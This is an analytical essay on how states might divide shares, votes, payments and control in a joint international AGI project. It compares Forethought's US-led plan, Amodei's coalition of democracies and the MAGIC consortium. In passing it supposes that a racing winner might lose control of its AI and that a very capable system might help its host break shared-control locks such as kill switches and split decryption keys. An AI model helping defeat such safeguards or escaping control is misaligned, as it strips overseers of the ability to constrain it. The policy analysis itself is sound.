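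An AGI race might not meet this condition, because a state may prefer one united rival to several separate ones. In the earlier spending contest for a prize of 100, a state got 25 against a united pair and 11.1 against two separate rivals. Three states still pass the test, since giving each of them 25 takes only 75. Ten states would fail it if each could match the combined spending of the other nine, because they would need 250.

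### The test on a climate model

Bosetti, Tavoni and colleagues applied the test to the whole world in *The Incentives to Participate in, and the Stability of, International Climate Coalitions* (2009), a paper for the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich economies. They used WITCH, a model of the economy, energy use and the climate that divides the world into 12 regions. Coalition members and outsiders choose emissions and investments as in the standard two-stage game. They ran the model with high and low estimates of climate damage, and with discount rates of 0.1% and 3% a year for future welfare.

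The study found that few coalitions could keep greenhouse gases below the equivalent of 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2100, even if their members cut their own emissions to zero. All of the coalitions that could do so included both China and India. Once the analysis included the cost of cutting emissions and free riding by outsiders, only a coalition of every region, except possibly Africa, could reach the target.

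The team then compared each region's welfare inside and outside these coalitions. Most regions were better off leaving the full coalition. Russia, the Middle East and China had some of the weakest reasons to join, partly because cutting emissions would cost them a lot.

Finally, they tested whether payments could change this. The full coalition produced a large enough net gain to compensate every region that would otherwise lose from cooperation. But after these payments, too little remained to give every region as much as it could get by leaving. The same was true of every smaller coalition that could have met the target.

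With high damage and a low discount rate, though, the rich countries could have closed the gap and kept everyone in by giving up a few per cent of their consumption over time. The model rules this out because it assumes each region takes its most profitable option. It also leaves out sanctions, trade links and any chance to renegotiate. In a follow-up, *Incentives and Stability of International Climate Coalitions*, Bosetti, Carraro and colleagues found smaller coalitions that did pass the test and could hold greenhouse gases to about 600 parts per million, but these collapsed under more ambitious targets.

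Nobody has comparable estimates for AGI. Governments would have to guess what the project was worth and what each could achieve alone, and each would have reason to exaggerate its own prospects.

### What is there to divide?

In climate policy, governments can make side payments without sending each other money. Bosetti and colleagues suggest giving some countries more emission permits, which they can sell. Members of an AGI project would also have several ways to compensate each other without sending money.

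| What a member receives | How finely members can divide it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Income | as finely as they like | most of it may arrive only after AGI |
| Computing power | by the chip or the hour | chips that a member holds at home make leaving easier |
| Access to models | by user, task or type of model | the operator can cut it off |
| Votes | as finely as they like | they are worth little if one member can outvote the rest |
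| Vetoes | a member has one or it doesn't | each extra veto makes deadlock more likely |
| Sites for data centres | one large building at a time | the host may seize them |

Chips in a member's own data centres are hard to take back, so they give that member little reason to stay. Suppose B receives its share of the surplus, 6.7, in chips. If it could keep them after leaving, its outside option would rise from 25 to 31.7, the same as it gets from the project. B would prefer chips to rented computing power because it could keep them if it left.

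Votes are even harder to value, because a member's power to block decisions often matters more than its share of the votes. If a simple majority decides, a state with 48% of the votes cannot change the outcome when another state has 52%.

### Shares and votes

The satellite organisation Intelsat is the usual model for dividing ownership and control of a shared technology. It began in 1964 under interim agreements, with an American company, Comsat, holding about 61% of the investment and the votes. Important decisions needed a vote share at least 12.5 percentage points above the largest member's, so the United States could block any decision but couldn't pass an important one alone.

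After its permanent agreements took effect in 1973, Intelsat regularly adjusted each member's investment share to match its use of the satellites. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board, and substantive decisions generally needed two-thirds of the votes, including those of at least four governors. As other countries used the network more, the American share fell to less than a quarter by the mid-1980s.

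Regular revision is useful because a division that satisfies everyone today may not do so in ten years. *Sticks and Carrots for the Design of International Climate Agreements with Renegotiations* (Weikard and Dellink, 2008) found that the best way to divide a coalition's worth changes once members can renegotiate. But Intelsat's rule might work less well for AGI, because satellite use spread as more countries built ground stations, whereas the heaviest user of an AGI project's computing power might well be the state that already led.

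Forethought bases its proposal on Intelsat. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founding members would hold 15% between them. All countries in good standing, meaning those that don't attack members or train frontier models without permission, would share 10%. Countries and companies that joined later could buy the remaining 23%.

Most of these shares would not be side payments, because founders would invest in proportion to their equity. A state that pays 52% of the costs and receives 52% of the profits gets only an ordinary investor's return. The exception is the 10% for countries in good standing, which they would receive for showing restraint. Half of it would be split equally among those countries and half by population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and 193 countries qualified, a country of 10 million people would get about $320 million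 a year. That would help a poor country, but it would give a state with a serious chance of building AGI no reason to stop trying.

The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to control most decisions, which need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or setting its basic aims, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). To reach two-thirds of the votes, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points, almost exactly what the other founders hold together.

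This check is weaker than it looks because companies could buy equity but couldn't vote. If companies bought 22 of the 23 points on sale and members counted only voting equity, the American share would reach two-thirds. Under the same counting rule, it would also reach two-thirds before any of those points had been sold. The only real limit on American power would then be the requirement that six founders agree, which Forethought's own draft treaty text leaves out.

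In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that private companies develop AGI under the supervision of their host government, and that investors around the world, including foreign governments, be able to buy shares. This needs no new international organisation and relies on property rights that most countries already recognise. It might also make losing the race less frightening, since a government that owned 5% of the winner would have a claim to 5% of its profits.

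But investors who pay the market price receive no side payment, and poor countries could afford very few shares. Foreign shareholders would also depend on the host government. If it put a special 60% tax on the company's profits, they would lose 60% of their income from the shares even though they kept all of them. A state that wanted security as well as dividends would still need some say over how the company used its systems.

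### Would the leader pay once it had AGI?

All these divisions depend on members receiving what the agreement promises, and much of that would come only after AGI. Forethought, for example, would promise countries in good standing "a fair share of newly-valuable resources" and respect for their sovereignty. Once AGI exists, the leader might no longer need its partners, which creates the commitment problem that Fearon described.

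Suppose B receives 11.7 of its 31.7 before AGI and 20 afterwards. B could get 25 by leaving at the start, so it stays only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that A will pay the 20. If B received 21.7 before AGI and only 10 afterwards, a one-third chance would be enough, so A can make up for a lack of trust by paying more of the total early.

Paying B early creates the opposite problem for A, because B could take the money and leave. Once B has received more than 6.7, what it is still owed is worth less than its original outside option of 25. A would want B to give up that option in step with the payments, for instance by closing part of its national programme before each instalment. Each step would make B more dependent on A, and B would have to be satisfied that the money it had already received made up for this. Early payments may also be hard to fund. Forethought expects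 the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and governments that struggled to raise that sum would have little left for side payments.

A could instead deposit assets with other countries and forfeit them if it broke its promise. If it owed B and C 43.3 after AGI, the assets would have to be worth more than that to A when the payment came due. Foreign bonds that seem valuable now might be worth little to a state whose economy was about to multiply, and a state with a decisive advantage could take them back. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and Russia continued its invasion of Ukraine. Deposits can probably secure ordinary debts between partners of similar strength, but not the promise of a share in AGI.

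Shared control is meant to prevent any one state from having the system to itself. In Forethought's proposal, half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its models and give each of the nine founders a part, so that at least six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. These measures are explicitly there in case the United States tries to take over after AGI.

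Suppose any one of the nine founders could shut the project down alone, and each had a 2% chance a year of doing so for bad reasons, independently of the others. The project would have a 17% chance of a needless shutdown each year. Requiring three founders to act together would cut that to less than 0.1%, but the United States could then disable the safeguard by winning over six of the other eight.

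Members also have to trust the locks. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each build a security processor for every AI chip. The chip would lock itself if the two processors disagreed, so neither bloc could use a hidden flaw in its own processor without the other noticing. Each bloc could also build one of two nested protective casings. Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost might be tolerable if overhead rose from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Countries outside both blocs could rely on the chips too, unless the blocs colluded.

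Shared control looks the most promising of the three because it doesn't depend on the leader still wanting to pay. But people must decrypt a model to use it, and a host with soldiers at the data centre may find a way to copy it then. A very capable system might also help its host break the locks. It makes sense to add early payments, since a partner that has already received part of its share loses less if the locks fail.

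The leader's partners would do better to settle votes, shares and keys before the project starts, because the leader could be more dominant than ever after AGI. Forethought's treaty would be an interim arrangement, as Intelsat's was, and members would settle the permanent terms no later than five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. But Intelsat's smaller members negotiated their permanent terms while the United States was becoming less dominant in space.

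## Whom do the proposals for a joint AGI project admit, and would those memberships hold?

The best way to divide control of a joint AGI project depends on who its members are, and the published proposals differ on membership. One starts with the United States and eight allies, another starts with the world's democracies, and a third is open to every state from the beginning. China could eventually join under all of them, but on very different terms.

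A state's share of the world's AI computing power gives a rough idea of what it could do alone. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, puts the American share at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%, which leaves about 5% for everyone else. The figures are round, but even fairly large errors wouldn't change the order.

### The United States and eight allies

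Forethought would start with nine founding countries. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry, so they could hold up the project by refusing to take part. Forethought acknowledges that this arrangement is unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything.

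Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would not be a founder because leaving it out might make China more willing to join, but it could buy shares later. China would not be a founder either, since Forethought presumes that the United States would not agree to it.

Forethought compares this plan with three alternatives:

| Alternative | Advantages of the US-led project with allies | Disadvantages |
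|---|---|---|
| American government project | no single country controls AGI, and pooled resources could give a larger lead | more bureaucracy, and more people who could leak secrets |
| Private companies under regulation | a single developer has less need to race and could have better security | more concentrated power, less innovation |
| UN-led project | easier to agree, fewer concessions to authoritarian states, no deadlock in the Security Council | less legitimate, and less likely to include China, which could lead to a race or a conflict |

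It prefers its own plan only tentatively and describes the note as work in progress.

The main hoped-for benefit is a lead long enough for the project to pause when its systems start to look dangerous. To get that lead, the project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. At the rate cited earlier, a tenfold larger run is worth about two years of algorithmic progress. If China tripled its own training runs in response, only about one year of that advantage would remain.

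The American government would get foreign researchers, first claim on new chips and help with the costs. If it preferred to go alone, the allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, ban their citizens from working on American projects or build their own "Airbus for AGI". Forethought concedes that governments are far from considering many of these threats today, but expects this to change if AGI seems close.

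The threat to continue without the United States is weak. The other eight founders can hold at most the 10% of computing power that is neither American nor Chinese, which is less than China has. Cutting off supplies to the United States would do more damage, but the chips already in American data centres would keep working for years.

The plan to put half of the project's data centres abroad would give the allies more leverage, but it conflicts with current American policy. On 20 November 2026, Trump told reporters that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

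China would gain little influence by joining. Even if it bought all the shares on sale (23% of the total), the United States and the other founders would hold 67%, just over the two-thirds required for major decisions. China would receive profits and the right to buy frontier chips. In return, it would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations. Countries that stayed out but accepted the same limit could still rent the project's models and trade in AI products. China would therefore mainly gain better chips by joining, and would have to weigh them against giving up its own attempt to build AGI.

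### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a broader group in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), in which democracies would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, speed up the approval of medicines developed with AI, and defend each other against attacks. Other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. Amodei hopes membership will become steadily more attractive until, ideally, the whole world joins.

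He wants democracies to lead because he expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power. He suggests that a country three years behind might be as outmatched as a medieval army facing soldiers from the Second World War.

Each state in the coalition would keep full authority over its own affairs, and members would not have to develop AGI together, so the coalition would not be a joint AGI project. A country that left would keep its own AI industry. Most members have very little AI industry, so losing the coalition's chips would hurt them badly, but the United States would lose much less by leaving.

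Amodei's coalition would probably attract members more easily than the coalition of middle powers discussed earlier, because the United States and the EU alone have about 80% of the world's AI computing power.

To join, China's government would have to make much larger changes, to how it rules as well as how it develops AI. In an earlier essay, Amodei hoped that adversaries would eventually be better off giving up competition with democracies than fighting a superior foe. Max Tegmark quotes this passage in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) and objects that China would respond by racing too. He calls the result a "suicide race", in which both sides would neglect safety and the winner might lose control of the system.

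Whether China would accept Amodei's terms depends partly on how far behind it falls. Amodei credits export controls with much of the American lead, and Anthropic argues in an article on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must protect their advantage in computing power. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in such controls. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China was probably many years behind in chips. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also said that China had ordered few of the second-tier Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was building its own.

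China's models are much closer to the frontier than its chips are. The nearest Chinese company could catch up in about six months if American developers paused, according to the estimate cited earlier. The restrictions may have slowed China down, but they have not produced a gap close to the three years that Amodei describes.

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) objects that the dangers would extend beyond the coalition's borders. A pathogen designed with AI could infect people anywhere, and inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, including countries the members don't trust. Ryan notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency were for rivals as well as friends. Many poorer countries are especially vulnerable to biological and cyber attacks, yet Amodei mentions them only as recipients of benefits.

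These objections are stronger against the coalition's safety rules than against its plans for defence, which don't need an adversary's consent. Amodei has since moved somewhat towards his critics. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that developers must slow down so that safety work can keep up. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), Amodei proposes independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among companies in democracies, and ultimately global coordination. Kumari adds that Amodei accepts that the democracies can slow down only so far by themselves, because China might catch up.

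### One project for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) a single project that any country could join. Its members would ban all other training above a set amount of computation. Hausenloy and colleagues think a system might become dangerous during training, which would make testing the finished system too late, so they want one closely supervised institution that can stop a run midway. Miotti and Wasil argue in *Taking control* (2023) that a project with no competitors would not have to race.

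MAGIC's low compute limit is a practical reason to invite every country. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ operations, a thousand times lower than Forethought's. At the speeds used earlier, a training run of that size takes about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips and 39 days, while a run at Forethought's limit would take 750,000 chips for the same time. The lower limit would cover many more models, but enforcing it would require nearly every country's help, because almost any country could host 750 chips. A few governments could monitor the handful of sites large enough for 750,000.

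MAGIC's limit, like others of its kind, would have to fall as algorithms improved. Scholefield and colleagues describe an even stricter proposal by Tolga Bilge. Under it, a joint laboratory would take over at 10²³ operations, and nobody, including the laboratory, could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵.

MAGIC would start with narrow scientific systems, and its first benefits might be new medical treatments. Discoveries cost almost nothing to share, so members would have little reason to turn applicants away. States that stayed out or broke the rules would lose access to advanced chips.

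Hausenloy and colleagues accept that admitting more people to the research makes it harder to keep dangerous findings secret. They would therefore let every country join the ban but restrict the most advanced research to a small, vetted group, and review findings before sharing them with member states. Most members would give up any attempt to build AGI in exchange for benefits from a project they couldn't fully inspect. Small states might accept that, since few of them could build AGI anyway, but the United States and China would want their own people in the research group.

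If both joined, no outsider would have more than about 5% of the world's computing power. The greater danger would then be that a member left. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting the project on a neutral site such as Singapore, which would make it harder for either power to seize the models. But if the American government left, it would still have the data centres on its own soil, which hold three-quarters of the world's computing capacity.

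The ban would begin in the United States and a few other countries that together oversee most advanced AI development, and a treaty would follow. The United States, which has the most to give up, would therefore have to move early. Hausenloy and colleagues say they don't address whether this is politically feasible.

### How secure is each membership?

| | United States and allies | Coalition of democracies | MAGIC |
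|---|---|---|---|
| What a member loses by leaving | frontier chips, votes and profits, but the United States loses little at first | shared chips and joint defence, but not its own AI industry | chips and research results, but not its existing data centres |
| What an outsider gains by joining | frontier chips, profits and a minority vote | chips, faster access to medicines, protection | research results, chips and a share of the income |
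| Whether insiders want it | yes as an investor, but not as a founder | yes if it meets their standards | yes for the ban, but few people for the research |
| What the strongest outsider can do | China can build frontier models with about 15% of computing power | the same | little, if the United States and China both join |

The last row has the strongest evidence. The exact shares are uncertain, but China already builds frontier models, and no state outside the two great powers has comparable resources.

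The answers about whether members would leave are mostly assumptions. They depend on whether allies would cut off the United States together, and the dispute over ASML's sales to China suggests that each ally would worry about its own losses. The gains from joining depend on how much better the members' systems would be than those outsiders could rent or download.

Forethought assumes that Washington would reject China as a founder, and recent policy fits that assumption. Pax Silica suggests that Washington will admit many partners quickly when it asks little of them, but it doesn't show that Washington would give them a say over AGI.

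### What Washington and Beijing have offered

Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have proposed a joint AGI project. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump opposed any global regulation that would control or restrain the technology, Interfax-Ukraine reports. But the next day he announced that he and Xi would agree on "joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU notes that he gave no details.

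Trump may object more to international bodies that could impose AI limits on the United States than to the limits themselves. If so, he might accept a bargain with China more readily than MAGIC, or even than Forethought's requirement that six founders approve major decisions.

Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Xinhua report cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes that the Chinese account of the meeting didn't mention American chip restrictions, although Beijing had threatened countermeasures two days earlier. Xi was asking for cooperation on safety, which is a much smaller commitment than developing AGI jointly.

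Chinese officials have also criticised exclusive arrangements, as Li Qiang did when he proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes a September editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, which compared the American companies' plan to slow down together to a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The editorial also called for cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone. It is not a formal government position, but Forethought's plan would invite the same complaint, because nine countries would settle the rules before inviting China.

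The United States and China have agreed on much less than any of these proposals would require. In September 2026, they set up a dialogue on AI and planned a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count. By the Shenzhen meeting, they had agreed only in principle to explore how to share such information, according to The Straits Times. The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first need its own system for making AI companies report incidents.

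Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had also agreed at Shenzhen that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. The two countries had reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons in November 2024. Such promises limit how armed forces use AI, but leave both countries free to develop it as fast as they like.

The two leaders plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where AsiaOne expects them to deal with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

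### Allies only, or both great powers?

Supporters of a club can point to this record, since two governments that haven't settled how to report an accident are unlikely to pool their best models soon. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the September summit's results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He thinks competition complicates cooperation because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

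Verification is difficult too. Ryan, who wants a broader system, acknowledges that the United States withdrew from talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, after a decade of work. Allies that already exchange secrets could start sooner, and their project would at least end the race among them. If the realistic alternative is a purely American project, a club that gives eight other countries some control could be a large improvement.

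One argument for including both the United States and China is that a club without one of them would still have a capable rival outside. If the club's lead were six months, it could pause for only about six months before that rival caught up. Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* makes this argument against racing, though it proposes that each country ban uncontrollable AGI at home, not that they build AGI together. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which measures that one country considers defensive look threatening to another. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that international collaboration is the rational American response to a Chinese model that matched recent American ones.

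A joint project would also have more to share if it were safer than a race. Suppose AGI is worth 100 in total, a race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a project that includes both powers carries a 5% risk. All states together could then expect 80 from the race or 95 from the project. The project could give each state what it expected from the race and have 15 left over. If the project were as risky as the race, nothing would be left over to persuade either power to join.

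The disagreement is therefore partly about how dangerous racing is and partly about what governments will accept. Both sides could be right, in which case governments will agree to nothing more than a club, and the club won't end the race. Forethought thinks American leaders would make much larger sacrifices if they expected AI to start improving itself very quickly, but that they will more likely see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. Leaders with that view have little reason to give China a share, unlike leaders who fear a catastrophe. Even if fear persuaded them to share, each country would still need to know that the other had no secret second project.
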